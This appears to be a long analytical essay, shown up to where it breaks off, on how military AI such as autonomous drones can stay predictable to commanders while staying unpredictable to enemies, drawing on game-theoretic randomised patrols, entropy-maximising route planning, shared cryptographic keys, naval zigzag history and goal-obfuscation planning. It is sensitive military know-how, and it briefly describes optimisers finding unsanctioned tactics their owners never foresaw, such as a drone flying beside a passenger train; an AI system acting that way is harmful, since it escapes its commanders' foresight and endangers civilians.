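# Military AI That Its Commanders Can Predict and Its Enemies Cannot

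## What it means for a military machine to be predictable, and to whom

Military artificial intelligence is software that takes over some of the work of fighting, such as finding a route, recognising a vehicle in a camera image or flying an aircraft. The extreme case is an autonomous weapon, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both define as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A weapon can meet this definition without much intelligence. The philosopher Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that it covers missiles that home in on radar transmitters and automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, both of which armed forces have used for decades. Commanders want to know what a machine will do without the enemy knowing too. This was a minor problem with older weapons, but it is more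 serious with newer ones, which learn from examples what to look for or how to manoeuvre.

### A drone without a radio link

On 6 July 2026 Russian forces sent a drone against a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), which retells a New York Times report, the onboard software, which its makers had trained to identify propane tanks, picked the tanks as the aim point. The drone missed them, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, only a small commercial computer of a kind that hobbyists buy.

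Leaving out the antenna makes military sense. Cheap jamming has let defenders in this war disable expendable drones without firing costlier interceptors, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes that advantage as disappearing once drones no longer depend on a radio link. Most drones still depend on one. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots fly them by hand until the last stretch, where neural networks recognise the target and steer, and adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. The newsletter Trench Art describes some Ukrainian designs in which the software takes over only if jamming cuts the link. Others navigate without satellite signals by matching roads and rivers in the camera image against stored satellite pictures, a method that Euromaidan Press' *How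 Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) attributes to the country's ministry.

Suppose a commander is about to launch a Zaporizhzhia-type drone into jammed airspace, where no order can reach it after release. Before launch, the commander has to know whether it will find the right area, what it will treat as a target, what it will do if smoke hides the target or the target has moved, when it will give up, and whether it could attack friendly vehicles. The enemy must not learn the time and line of approach, because it could then place guns along the route. Nor should it learn which visual features trigger an attack, since a net or a plywood dummy might then defeat every drone running the same software. The difficulty starts with how the drone identifies targets, because the commander has to understand this and also keep it from the enemy.

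### Foresight belongs to an observer

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can answer the question of what it will do. This covers correct results as well as errors, because a system can work exactly as designed and still do something that nobody foresaw or wanted. The definition leaves open who "one" is. For a weapon, the identity of that observer matters more than anything else in the definition, so predictability here means how well a given observer, with given information, can say in advance what a system will do.

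*Predictable AI* is the name of a small research field, and its founding paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), builds this relativity into a formula. The paper applies it to forecasts of success or safety, but it works for a machine's moves as well. Let F be the set of forecasting methods that an observer can afford, given the data, time and computing power at hand. Each method p gives probabilities, and a score S compares them with what then happens, v, with 0 for a perfect forecast. The machine's unpredictability is the best average score that any affordable method reaches:

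Q = min over p in F of E[S(p, v)]

A drone passes a certain ridge on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. An observer who knows those odds can predict its route with a minimum average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. An observer who knows only that there are two routes, and gives each a probability of 0.5, has an error of 0.25. If the flight computer chose the turn before take-off, someone who read the choice from the computer has an error of 0. The errors differ only because the observers know different things about the same drone. An enemy who captures the drone intact and runs its software on a test bench enlarges F, which makes the drone more predictable to that enemy even though nobody has altered it.

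Predictability also differs by what the observer foresees. Action predictability is foreseeing the system's exact moves, outcome predictability is foreseeing its result, and limit predictability is foreseeing what it will never do. An outcome can be predictable even when the actions leading to it are not. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) notes that people predict the outcome of physical processes without following particular atoms. British doctrine has used the same distinction between actions and outcomes to define autonomy. A commander's intent also relies on it, because it briefly states the purpose and end state and leaves the method to subordinates.

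A commander may be able to predict an attack drone's path, its result and the limits on where it can explode to different degrees. Suppose one version destroys its target on 95 flights out of 100 but chooses its approach from wind, cloud and terrain as it flies. Its commander can predict the result fairly well and the path hardly at all. A cruder version flies through fixed points and dives on fixed coordinates. Its commander knows every turn, but a truck it was sent to hit may have left. A third version searches freely inside a box on the map, and its fuse cannot arm outside that box. Its commander can't predict where it will fly or whether it will hit anything, but still knows that it will not blow up a village ten kilometres away.

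The first version's score of 95 does not show what happens on the other five flights. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. Hitting debris by mistake does little harm, but the miss in Zaporizhzhia struck a wall with people near it. No one could have learned in advance from an average hit rate what a miss might strike.

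### Reliability, understanding and control

The fullest attempt to clarify the vocabulary for weapons is *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in September 2020. Diplomats had by then argued for years about "black box" weapons, whose inputs and outputs people can see without seeing the process that connects them. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said it was still unclear what "predictable" and "understandable" meant for such a system.

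Holland Michel's most useful example, which Wood quotes, is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable and engineers know very well how it responds to any given input, the people who send it in cannot know what it will meet inside, so they cannot know exactly what it will do. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability and holds that every autonomous system has some of it, because people build such systems to handle situations their operators cannot anticipate.

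Wood answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a fully deterministic program. Wood thinks the question should be whether people can predict what the machine will do given various inputs. That seems right for a test range or a weapons review. But a commander at the moment of launch also needs a fair idea of which inputs are coming. In war the enemy supplies many of them, and has every reason to choose ones that nobody tested. Wood also grants that training can never cover every scenario from every angle and in all weathers, so a learning system will almost always be able to surprise its owners.

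An unreliable system, one that often fails, can still be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six self-driving systems that are equally reliable, each performing at 62.5 per cent overall. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another as fog thickens, and two depend on both. The last two show no simple pattern. Passengers who know the first system's weakness can avoid winding roads, but they have no similar way to avoid failures in the last two. Likewise, a drone that always fails in fog is still a usable weapon on clear days. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which one can forecast adequate performance. It also notes that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone is not enough to recommend a system.

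Holland Michel was more pessimistic about failure in a second UNIDIR study, *Known Unknowns* (2021). Battlefields are dynamic and hostile, so the data a machine gathers there will differ from the data its builders tested it on. In UNIDIR's announcement, he called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is probably too strong as a rule, because people can often foresee where failures will cluster, even when they cannot foresee a particular failure. A validity envelope records those clusters, but one drawn from peacetime tests may not hold against an opponent trying to push the machine out of it.

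Understandability concerns why a system acts as it does. According to UNIDIR's summary of its 2020 study, AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. Wood argues that soldiers can learn to predict a weapon without being able to explain its decisions. They need to know when it will work and when it will not, and they can learn this through long practice with it, much as handlers learn the habits of animals in combat roles. Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which software marked the parts of a dog's picture that supported the label "Siberian husky", and then marked almost the same parts as support for "transverse flute".

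An experiment from July 2026 suggests that people are poor judges of how well they can predict a program. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 online workers predict how a program would classify the sentiment of sentences. They varied the program's explanations and the amount of random noise in its estimates, and asked participants how predictable it seemed. Participants who saw explanations as heatmaps rated the program more predictable than those who saw the same information as bar charts, but predicted it no better. Noise made predictions markedly worse but did not change the ratings. The simple correlation between perceived predictability and prediction accuracy was 0.05. A more flexible statistical model did link higher ratings to somewhat better predictions. In the same model, however, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well.

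The researchers suspect this happened because participants mistook their own opinion of each sentence for knowledge of the program. Labelling sentences is very different from combat, but soldiers could make the same mistake with a program that identifies tanks, because they have their own opinion of what a tank looks like.

Control is the power to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct it while it runs. It can partly make up for an inability to predict what the system will do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers recognition software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as armed. The mistake ends there if a human reviews the video, but the same software in an autonomous weapon can lead to an attack that nobody could have foreseen. Some makers keep a human involved for this reason. Perennial Autonomy, which builds the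 Bumblebee drone, told Janes that it does not support fully autonomous target selection. A cable can also preserve control where radio fails. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia is testing a version of its Molniya drone on a glass fibre, which would let an operator control it without a radio link that could be jammed. If a drone has no link of any kind, its commander can influence what it does only before launch.

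### What foresight and surprise are each for

Each military unit plans around where it expects the others to be. A drone that takes a clever route through a corridor reserved for friendly helicopters harms its own side even if it hits its target. The worst result is fratricide, the killing of one's own troops. A commander can guard against it by trusting the machine to tell friend from foe, or by knowing that it will never enter areas where friendly troops are. The second safeguard requires only limit predictability, meaning that the commander knows what limits the machine will stay within, and it still works if the recognition software fails.

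The law also requires foresight. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must refrain if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. People must make both judgements in advance, and if a drone has no communications link, they cannot make them after launch. It is unsettled how far an opaque machine can satisfy these rules. The first of ten questions listed in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense of separating military from civilian targets, when nobody can explain its outcome.

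*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unpredictable outputs among the ways AI weapons could cause escalation, the growth of a fight beyond what either side intended. A government that wants to send a limited signal has to know that its machines will keep the signal limited. It may also help if the adversary can predict what those machines will do. Borrie (2023), in *Strategic Technologies*, a UNIDIR brief on nuclear risk, urges nuclear-armed states to improve "strategic predictability" and to clarify or restrict behaviour linked to their new capabilities. That advice is hard to reconcile with trying to be unpredictable to the enemy in every respect.

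The wish to surprise an enemy is nonetheless very old. Sun Tzu wrote that all warfare is based on deception. The US Army included surprise in its first official list of principles of war, in 1921, and American joint doctrine still lists it, defining it as striking at a time or place, or in a manner, for which the enemy is unprepared. A defender has limited guns, troops and attention and must place them before knowing where the attack will fall. If they are in the wrong place, the attacker fights a weaker opponent until they can be moved. Guessing correctly doesn't help a defender who does so too late to move them. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, wrote that surprise lies at the root of all operations without exception, but he warned in the same chapter of *On War* that friction usually spoils it in practice and that it rarely brings great strategic success.

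### Machines that search for what wins

Whether a machine can surprise people depends on how it gets its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Engineers can write a policy by hand, for example by programming a drone to climb and fly home if its link is dead for ten seconds. Anyone who has read that rule can foresee the climb. A system can also learn its policy, which may then consist of millions of numbers in a neural network that turns a camera image into a steering command. Nobody wrote those numbers, and reading them reveals little about what the drone will do over a particular town.

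Reinforcement learning is one way to produce such a policy. The system tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. For a drone, the score might reward hits and penalise being shot down. In open-ended optimisation, the system keeps searching for higher-scoring actions, with no fixed list of methods and no score that counts as good enough. Choosing the safest of five approved routes is also optimisation, but the drone's owners have seen all five. An open-ended search might find that the drone survives longest when it flies close beside a passenger train, which nothing in the score forbids and its owners may never have thought to rule out. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the general hazard as sub-goals that serve the machine's main objective but conflict with human values.

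How much such training reduces predictability depends partly on when it ends. If engineers freeze the policy before launch, they can run it thousands of times in simulation and measure how it tends to behave, even though they cannot read the policy itself. If the machine keeps learning in the field, its policy may no longer be the one they tested, and Wood treats this as a much deeper kind of unpredictability. Predictability also depends on the setting. Wood thinks that the AI pilots in a simulated dogfighting contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are almost certainly opaque in some of their decisions, but that targeting mistakes are far less likely in combat between fighter jets. It may therefore be hard to predict how these pilots will move, but not what they will shoot at.

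The case for thinking that armed forces face a real dilemma then rests on three premises.

1. Surprise wins fights: a force whose enemy cannot foresee its actions does better than one whose enemy can.
2. Free optimisation produces surprise: a system that searches without a fixed list of methods finds actions that opponents do not expect.
3. The same freedom reduces the commander's foresight: the people who own the system do not expect those actions either.

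If all three premises hold, an army that makes its weapons more surprising becomes less able to know what they will do. The argument has gaps, because "surprise" and "foresight" can refer to moves, results or limits, and because commander and enemy have different information. Suppose no one can predict a drone's path, but its owners alone know where it can never strike. This drone would satisfy the second premise and much of the third, yet its commander would still know what matters most about it. The following sections test each premise.

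## Hiding the next move from the enemy with randomness and shared secrets

A commander can surprise an enemy by choosing at random between two familiar routes. The enemy knows both routes but cannot tell which one comes next. The supposed dilemma is therefore wrong to tie surprise to machines that search freely for whatever wins. Randomness is the simplest source of unpredictability, and what a commander gives up by using it can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

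### A convoy with two routes

A convoy must take a northern or a southern route. The enemy has enough submarines to ambush only one route, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. An ambush costs the convoy ten ships in the north, where help is far away, or four in the south. If the enemy picks the wrong route, every ship gets through.

| | Enemy waits in the north | Enemy waits in the south |
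|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 10 ships lost | 0 |
| Convoy goes south | 0 | 4 ships lost |

A cautious commander sends every convoy south. The enemy notices, waits there, and sinks four ships each time. The alternative is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. Let p be the probability of going north. An enemy waiting in the north then sinks 10p ships on average, and an enemy waiting in the south sinks 4(1 − p). Raising p makes the first figure larger and the second smaller, so the commander gets the best guarantee where the two are equal:

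10p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 2/7 and an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.86 ships

A commander who goes north at random two times in seven loses 2.86 ships per convoy on average, wherever the enemy waits. An enemy who learns the figure of 2/7, perhaps from a captured order, cannot use it, so only the result of each draw has to stay secret. A commander who always goes south loses 8/7 of a ship more per convoy to an enemy who knows the habit. Game theorists call this extra loss the policy's exploitability. The poker program Libratus used similar random mixtures to choose its bet sizes.

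Randomizing the route helps only if the odds are right. A commander who tosses a fair coin goes north half the time, and an enemy waiting there sinks five ships on average, which is worse than the four lost by always going south. Any probability p of going north between 0 and 0.4 does better than always going south, and anything above 0.4 does worse. A fair coin makes the route as hard to guess as possible, but it too often sends the convoy north, where the enemy sinks more ships if it guesses correctly.

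Choosing the route at random, even with the best odds, raises the convoy's worst possible loss from four ships to ten. The enemy's best mixture is also two parts north to five parts south. If both sides play this way, the convoy loses ten ships in 4 cases out of 49, four ships in 25 and none in the other 20. A navy that can replace four ships but not ten might reasonably refuse to randomize, although randomizing would lower its average loss. Randomizing therefore makes both the route and the result harder for the commander to predict, even in this game, which involves no learning or artificial intelligence.

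Suppose headquarters forbids the northern route for this reason. The commander gains limit predictability, since no convoy can now lose ten ships. But once the enemy learns of the ban, it can predict the route again, and the expected loss returns to four. Keeping the ban secret helps only for a while. Under the 2/7 mixture, ten southern convoys in a row would occur about once in 29 times, so an enemy who sees ten in a row has good reason to suspect a rule. A softer limit, such as going north at most once in ten voyages, lowers the expected loss only to 3.6 ships and still allows the ten-ship disaster. With just two routes, every restriction on the commander's choice gives the enemy valuable information.

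### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this reasoning in August 2007. They had too few officers to check every road into the airport and too few dog teams to search all eight terminals for bombs. A program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) drew up the schedules for both. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) describe how they built and tested the program in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*.

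They modelled the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other watches before it responds. The police commit to a set of odds for their patrols. The attacker may study the patrols for months, work out those odds and choose the most promising target. The program therefore needs to keep only the next random draw secret, not the odds.

The calculation starts with four numbers for each target. In one of the researchers' illustrations, an attack on a guarded target is worth 5 to the police and −10 to the attacker, and an attack on an unguarded one is worth −20 and 30. If police guard the target with probability c, the two sides can expect:

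police: 5c − 20(1 − c) = 25c − 20

attacker: −10c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 40c

At c = 3/4 the attacker can expect to gain nothing. Guarding every target that often would take more officers than the police have, so the program looks for the probabilities that leave the police best off, assuming the attacker then picks the target that is best for him. It can also allow for several kinds of attacker. The police might, for example, put a 20 per cent chance on a well-financed group and 80 per cent on an amateur, with different payoffs for each. The program then draws a schedule from the probabilities and shows it as a spreadsheet with a row for each hour.

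Officers can overrule the draw by forcing a checkpoint at a given time and place, forbidding one, or requiring at least one. Jain and colleagues meant these options for exceptional circumstances, because a checkpoint that officers always forbid works like the closed northern route. The program warns users when their constraints make it schedule something very unlikely. In practice, officers left the schedules alone. They objected to the first dog patrols, though, which the program had planned in minute detail, and accepted looser ones that let them respond to events.

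People are bad at being random, which is one reason to let a program make the draw. The airport's old schedules rotated checkpoints around the roads with random changes, but never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running. In simulations, Jain and colleagues let an attacker with simple pattern-recognition methods watch for up to 100 days, and it exploited both a strict rotation and a random schedule that never repeated. ARMOR's schedules did better than either. The researchers also compared ARMOR's placement of dog teams with a schedule that gave every terminal the same chance. Across four versions of the game, the police averaged a score of 1.11 with three teams under ARMOR and −1.47 with six teams placed at equal odds. Equal odds failed for the same reason as the fair coin in the convoy game.

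In the dog-team comparison, though, the simulated attacker behaves exactly as in ARMOR's model and the payoffs are the ones ARMOR optimises, so assigning teams with equal odds could not have beaten ARMOR with the same number of teams. It could have won with twice as many, so ARMOR's win with three teams against six is a real finding. The simulation measures how large ARMOR's advantage is if the model is right, but it can't show that real attackers value the terminals as the police think they do.

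Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Checkpoints turned up 30 drug offences in 2008, the first full year with ARMOR, against 4 in the 15 months before its introduction. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the number of checkpoints also changed. Drug finds are also weak evidence about attackers who study patrols for months. The researchers never ran a controlled trial, because it would have meant switching between old and new schedules for six months to a year while the threat, the economy and the number of travellers stayed the same. An attacker watching the trial would also have reacted to the switching. The researchers point instead to the continued use of the system, whose checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009. This shows that a security force can operate with randomised orders, but it is still unknown whether those orders deterred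 anyone.

ARMOR draws the police patrol schedule at random before the shift starts. A dog handler can therefore read tomorrow's post in the spreadsheet, while someone watching from the car park knows at most the odds of where the handler will be.

### Random paths that still complete the task

A drone crossing a city makes hundreds of choices, and one badly placed random turn could take it over a school. Its designers need to spread randomness across the whole path without spoiling the mission. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this.

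They measure unpredictability by entropy. If a choice has possible results with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A result that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1, and the convoy's 2/7 mixture has 0.86.

The researchers describe the machine's world as a Markov decision process. This is a list of states the machine can be in (say, squares on a map), the actions open to it in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy π sets the odds of each action. The entropy of the whole path is then a weighted sum over the states:

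H(π) = Σₛ ξₛ Lₛ, where Lₛ = −Σₜ P(s,t) log₂ P(s,t)

Here P(s,t) is the probability of moving from state s to state t under the policy, so Lₛ is the entropy of the next step from s. The weight ξₛ is the number of times the machine can be expected to visit s. The method looks for the policy with the largest H(π) among those that satisfy

Pr(the machine completes its task) ≥ β

where the designer sets β, the minimum chance of success. Designers write the task in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. It can express "never enter region A" or "visit A first, then B", so it can state an operating limit and a mission in the same formula.

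Uneven odds at some forks often make a route harder to predict than tossing a fair coin at every fork. Suppose a road forks once, and the right branch runs straight to the destination while the left branch forks again. Fair coins give the three routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Turning left at the first fork with probability 2/3, and still tossing a fair coin at the second, makes all three routes equally likely and raises the entropy to 1.58 bits. Savas and colleagues give a small example like this and show that a computer can find the best odds efficiently for much larger maps.

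Their tests show that a more demanding mission leaves less room for randomness. In one grid world, the machine needed at least 14 steps on average to reach its target without touching a forbidden square. It kept to the shortest paths when allowed only 14 steps, and spread out over many more when allowed 60. In a second grid, they gave the machine five tasks, each with one more place to visit than the last, but kept the limit at 33 steps. An imaginary observer who knew the task and all the odds needed fewer yes-or-no questions to work out the machine's moves when the task was tighter. The two tightest tasks forced the machine along an S-shaped path that left it little to randomise.

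Making a path less predictable can also mean accepting a lower chance of success. In a randomly generated world where no policy could succeed more than 75 per cent of the time, the paths became harder to predict as the researchers lowered the required chance of success, β. At β = 0.5, their method made the observer ask twice as many questions as an older algorithm did. Few commanders would accept a drone that fails half the time to make its route harder for the enemy to guess.

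A path can also have high entropy and still be easy to predict from minute to minute. Suppose a drone hovers at a junction and has a 1/100 chance of leaving each minute. By Savas and colleagues' formula for this kind of loop, its path has an entropy of about 8 bits, and lowering the chance of leaving further would raise the entropy without limit. Yet an enemy who predicts each minute that the drone will stay is right 99 times in 100, and has plenty of time to aim. The researchers avoid such cases by capping the expected time to finish. For machines that patrol without end, *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) uses the average entropy per step.

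The measure also leaves out the stakes. In the convoy game, flipping a fair coin maximizes entropy but loses five ships against an enemy waiting in the north. Savas and colleagues model an observer who only watches and guesses, and they leave adversaries who act on their guesses to future work. A military planner would have to include the damage from each correct guess in the calculation.

Still, the work answers part of the question about limits. With β set at 1, every path the policy can produce avoids the forbidden squares, so a commander knows the machine will never enter them, provided that the map and the probabilities in the model are correct. How much unpredictability a ban removes depends on how many routes it leaves. The convoy's ban on the north left a single route, which the enemy could predict, but a ban on flying over a school may leave a drone with hundreds of good ones. The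 commander still can't foresee the machine's next turn any better than the enemy can, because the policy makes each random choice on the spot.

### A route that only one side can compute

The commander can recover that foresight by making the random draw before launch and keeping a record of it. For a single convoy, the record can go in a sealed envelope. For a drone that makes many flights, a more convenient method is a cryptographic key, a secret number that both the commander and the drone's computer hold.

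Before each flight, the commander and the drone both feed the key and the flight number into the same formula, which produces a long string of digits that looks random to anyone without the key. The first part of the string gives a number from 1 to 7, with 1 or 2 meaning north and the rest south. Later digits can set the height, the minute of departure and every turn. The commander can compute the whole route at any time without a radio link, which matters when the drone flies through jamming. Even if the enemy knows the formula, the odds and the list of possible routes, their best forecast is a 2/7 chance of north. On the squared-error measure of unpredictability, that forecast has an error of 10/49, or about 0.20, while the commander's error is 0.

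Navies used a paper version of this in both world wars. A submarine can calculate where to aim a torpedo at a ship sailing in a straight line, so ships zigzagged. Ships in a convoy had to turn together. The Admiralty's *Zig-Zag Diagrams for Single Ships and Convoys* (1940) gave British captains some forty numbered patterns. Under diagram 10, a convoy turned 22½ degrees to starboard after 6 minutes, came back to its main course after 15, turned to port after 21, and so on until the pattern began again after an hour. A captain who knew the diagram number and the starting time knew every turn the other ships would make.

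The crews used clocks to time their turns. The Clockworks describes a merchant ship's clock with adjustable brass contacts around its dial. When the minute hand touched a contact, an alarm signalled the crew to change course. According to a label on the clock, the whole convoy acts in unison "in theory". Royal Museums Greenwich's *Zig-zagging* (2014) calls the tactic top secret.

The booklet also recorded how much each pattern slowed a convoy's progress. Under diagram 10, a convoy's forward progress was 96 per cent of the distance it sailed. Diagram 33, for especially dangerous waters, had turns of up to 90 degrees and reduced this to 69 per cent, so a passage that took ten hours in a straight line took about fourteen and a half. Unpredictability also made the drone in the grid world take longer. The Admiralty told captains that more complex patterns gave more protection, and that they should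 change patterns from day to day so the enemy would not become familiar with them.

That instruction points to a weakness in the scheme. Most of the patterns repeated after one or two hours, so a submarine crew could watch a full cycle and predict the next. A crew with a captured copy of the booklet would need even less time. Choosing among forty equally likely patterns gives only a little over 5 bits of entropy, so a few observed turns might identify the one in use. A modern key can generate a sequence that never repeats in practice, and an enemy who captures the formula still can't work out the sequence without the key.

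How much zigzagging helped ships evade submarines is uncertain. According to the Veterans Breakfast Club, naval experts warned when the tactic was new in the First World War that it could carry a ship toward a submarine as well as away from one. In 1945 an American court-martial convicted Captain Charles McVay of hazarding the cruiser USS *Indianapolis* by failing to zigzag before a Japanese submarine sank it. According to the U.S. Department of War, the submarine's commander, Mochitsura Hashimoto, testified that he could have allowed for the manoeuvre and sunk the ship anyway. Unpredictable turns don't help much if an attacker can cover everywhere the ship might go.

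Radio is a cleaner example, because a receiver can follow changes that would be impractical for a ship. The actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil received a patent in August 1942 for a torpedo guidance system that jumped among 88 frequencies. A mechanism like the paper rolls of a player piano kept the changes synchronised, according to the American Physical Society. An enemy without the roll would have had to jam all 88 frequencies or guess, with a 1 in 88 chance each time if the sequence was well mixed. The US Navy doubted that the invention was practical, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Hollywood Bombshell Who Invented an Indispensable War Technology*, but the drone's key works on the same principle, because only friendly forces have the sequence needed to predict each change.

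A shared secret stops protecting its owners once the enemy learns it. German codebreakers read some Allied convoy messages during the Second World War. The American study *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications* estimated that this intelligence doubled the rate at which U-boats made contact with convoys, and probably led to more than 60 additional sinkings. Allied commanders used the messages to know where their own ships were going, so the Germans could predict some of those movements too. A drone's key can likewise leak from any headquarters, pilot or neighbouring unit that receives it. Giving each flight its own key limits the harm, because an enemy who recovers a crashed drone intact then learns only that drone's route.

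Commanders can also undermine the randomness themselves by rejecting draws they dislike. Suppose the convoy commander draws "north" a week ahead, thinks about the ten ships and orders a second draw. If the commander does this every time "north" comes up, the real probability of going north is zero, whatever the official odds. To benefit from randomness, a commander has to accept frightening draws, and seeing them early makes this harder. ARMOR's warnings about unlikely schedules guard against a similar temptation.

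A harder limit applies to machines that react to what they meet, because a key lets the commander compute only the choices that depend on nothing else. If the drone may also turn away from an anti-aircraft gun that nobody knew about, the commander can reconstruct its flight afterwards from the key and the sensor records, but cannot predict it before launch. Holland Michel's drone in the tunnels has the same problem, and sharing more secrets does not solve it. Shared keys work best for decisions that need no new information, such as when to leave and which of several approved corridors to use.

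### One action, two observers

A key hides a plan until the machine starts to move. After that, both friends and enemies can watch it and infer where it is going. Planning researchers call an action legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and use the term obfuscation when the observer can't. For instance, a robot building a chair reveals its goal if it picks up the seat first, but not if it starts with the legs, which could also be for a table.

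That example comes from *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), which covers planning for one observer at a time. Its method finds a plan that leaves at least k goals possible when the observer is an enemy, or at most j when the observer is a friend. A commander has both observers watching at once. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) addresses this harder problem. Its setup has a machine with one true goal, a list of n candidate goals that everyone knows, a friendly observer C and a hostile observer X.

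Each observer keeps a set of situations that are still possible, which the researchers call a belief. When the machine acts, it enters a new state, and each observer receives a signal that depends on that observer's sensors. Different actions may produce the same signal. The observer then updates the belief by keeping every state that some action could have reached from the old set and that would have produced the signal just received:

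Bₜ = { s′ : some action a leads from a state s in Bₜ₋₁ to s′, and O(a, s′) = oₜ }

O is the observer's sensor model, the rule that links actions and states to signals, and oₜ is the signal at step t. C and X go through the same steps with different versions of O. At the end of the plan, let G_X be the number of candidate goals that X's belief still allows and G_C the number that C's belief allows. The goal difference is

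GD = (G_X − G_C) / (n − 1)

A score of 1 means the friend knows the goal and the enemy cannot rule out any possible goal. A score of 0 means they are equally well informed, and a negative score means the plan has confused the friend more than the enemy.

The paper's example is a truck that has to deliver two packages. There are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, which makes six possible pairs. The friendly observer has a database of barcodes and can tell which factory a package came from. The hostile observer sees only packages. If the truck takes one from each factory, the friend still has four pairs to choose from and the enemy has six, for a score of (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which two they are, while the enemy, who watched the same loading, still has six possibilities, for a score of (6 − 1)/5 = 1.

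Kulkarni and colleagues wrote two programs to find such plans. One finds the best-scoring plan of a given length, but it could handle only the three simplest of their six test settings, such as a robot moving on an 8 × 8 grid. The other searches for any plan that meets preset values of k and j. If all goals are equally likely and both observers reason perfectly, such a plan gives the enemy at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true goal and the friend at least a 1/j chance. This second program ran faster and produced shorter plans, but with lower scores.

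The three harder settings were standard planning problems about stacking blocks and delivering goods, with five candidate goals each. The search program's average scores were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36, and it ran out of time on 7 of the 90 problems. With five goals, a score of 0.25 means that the enemy has one more goal to consider than the friend has. This is a modest advantage, especially since the friend had better sensors in these settings. Even so, the program scored higher than methods designed only to hide from the enemy or only to inform the friend. Those methods sometimes had negative scores.

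All of this depends on the two observers perceiving differently. If friend and enemy start with the same knowledge and receive the same signals, their beliefs are identical at every step, and every plan scores 0. Kulkarni and colleagues state this condition in a footnote and add that the machine must know what both observers can sense. They count prior communication and background knowledge, as well as hardware, as part of an observer's sensors. A shared key can therefore meet the condition, because an ally who has it can infer from a left turn which target comes next, while the enemy sees only the turn. Knowing what the enemy can sense is harder, because armed forces hide their best sensors to keep opponents from learning what they can detect.

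The researchers also observe that a machine may have to be deliberately less legible to its friends to hide from its enemies. Suppose a drone could be heading for a bridge, a depot or a radar station. If it follows the road, friendly troops can tell it is going for the bridge, but the enemy can rule out the radar station. If it flies over the forest, the enemy can't rule out any target, but friendly troops are left with two possibilities. Both plans score 0.5. A commander who insists that the enemy be unable to rule out any of the three targets has to choose the forest route and leave friendly troops in some doubt.

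The score rates those two plans equally, but a commander might prefer one. Confusing friendly troops about whether the drone is heading towards them could get people killed, while giving the enemy one more possibility to consider may gain very little. Setting k and j separately works better in such cases, because it lets a commander first put a firm limit on the friend's confusion. The score also counts goals at the end of the plan, and a helicopter crew that learns the drone's destination only as the drone arrives has no time to get out of its way.

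The 1/k guarantee depends on the enemy reasoning only from the signals. An enemy with a captured copy of the planning program could run it on every candidate goal and rule out any goal for which the program would have chosen a visibly different path. A planner could counter this by drawing at random from several acceptable plans, using a key that friendly forces also hold. Some of those plans would be slower or riskier than the best one, and the commander would have to accept them whenever they were drawn.

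## How open-ended learning produces tactics that surprise both sides

Randomness and shared keys can only hide which option a machine picks from those somebody has already listed. A machine that learns by trial and error can find options that nobody listed. An enemy is unlikely to have prepared for a manoeuvre that no pilot has ever flown, but the machine's commander has never seen it either.

### Training against earlier copies

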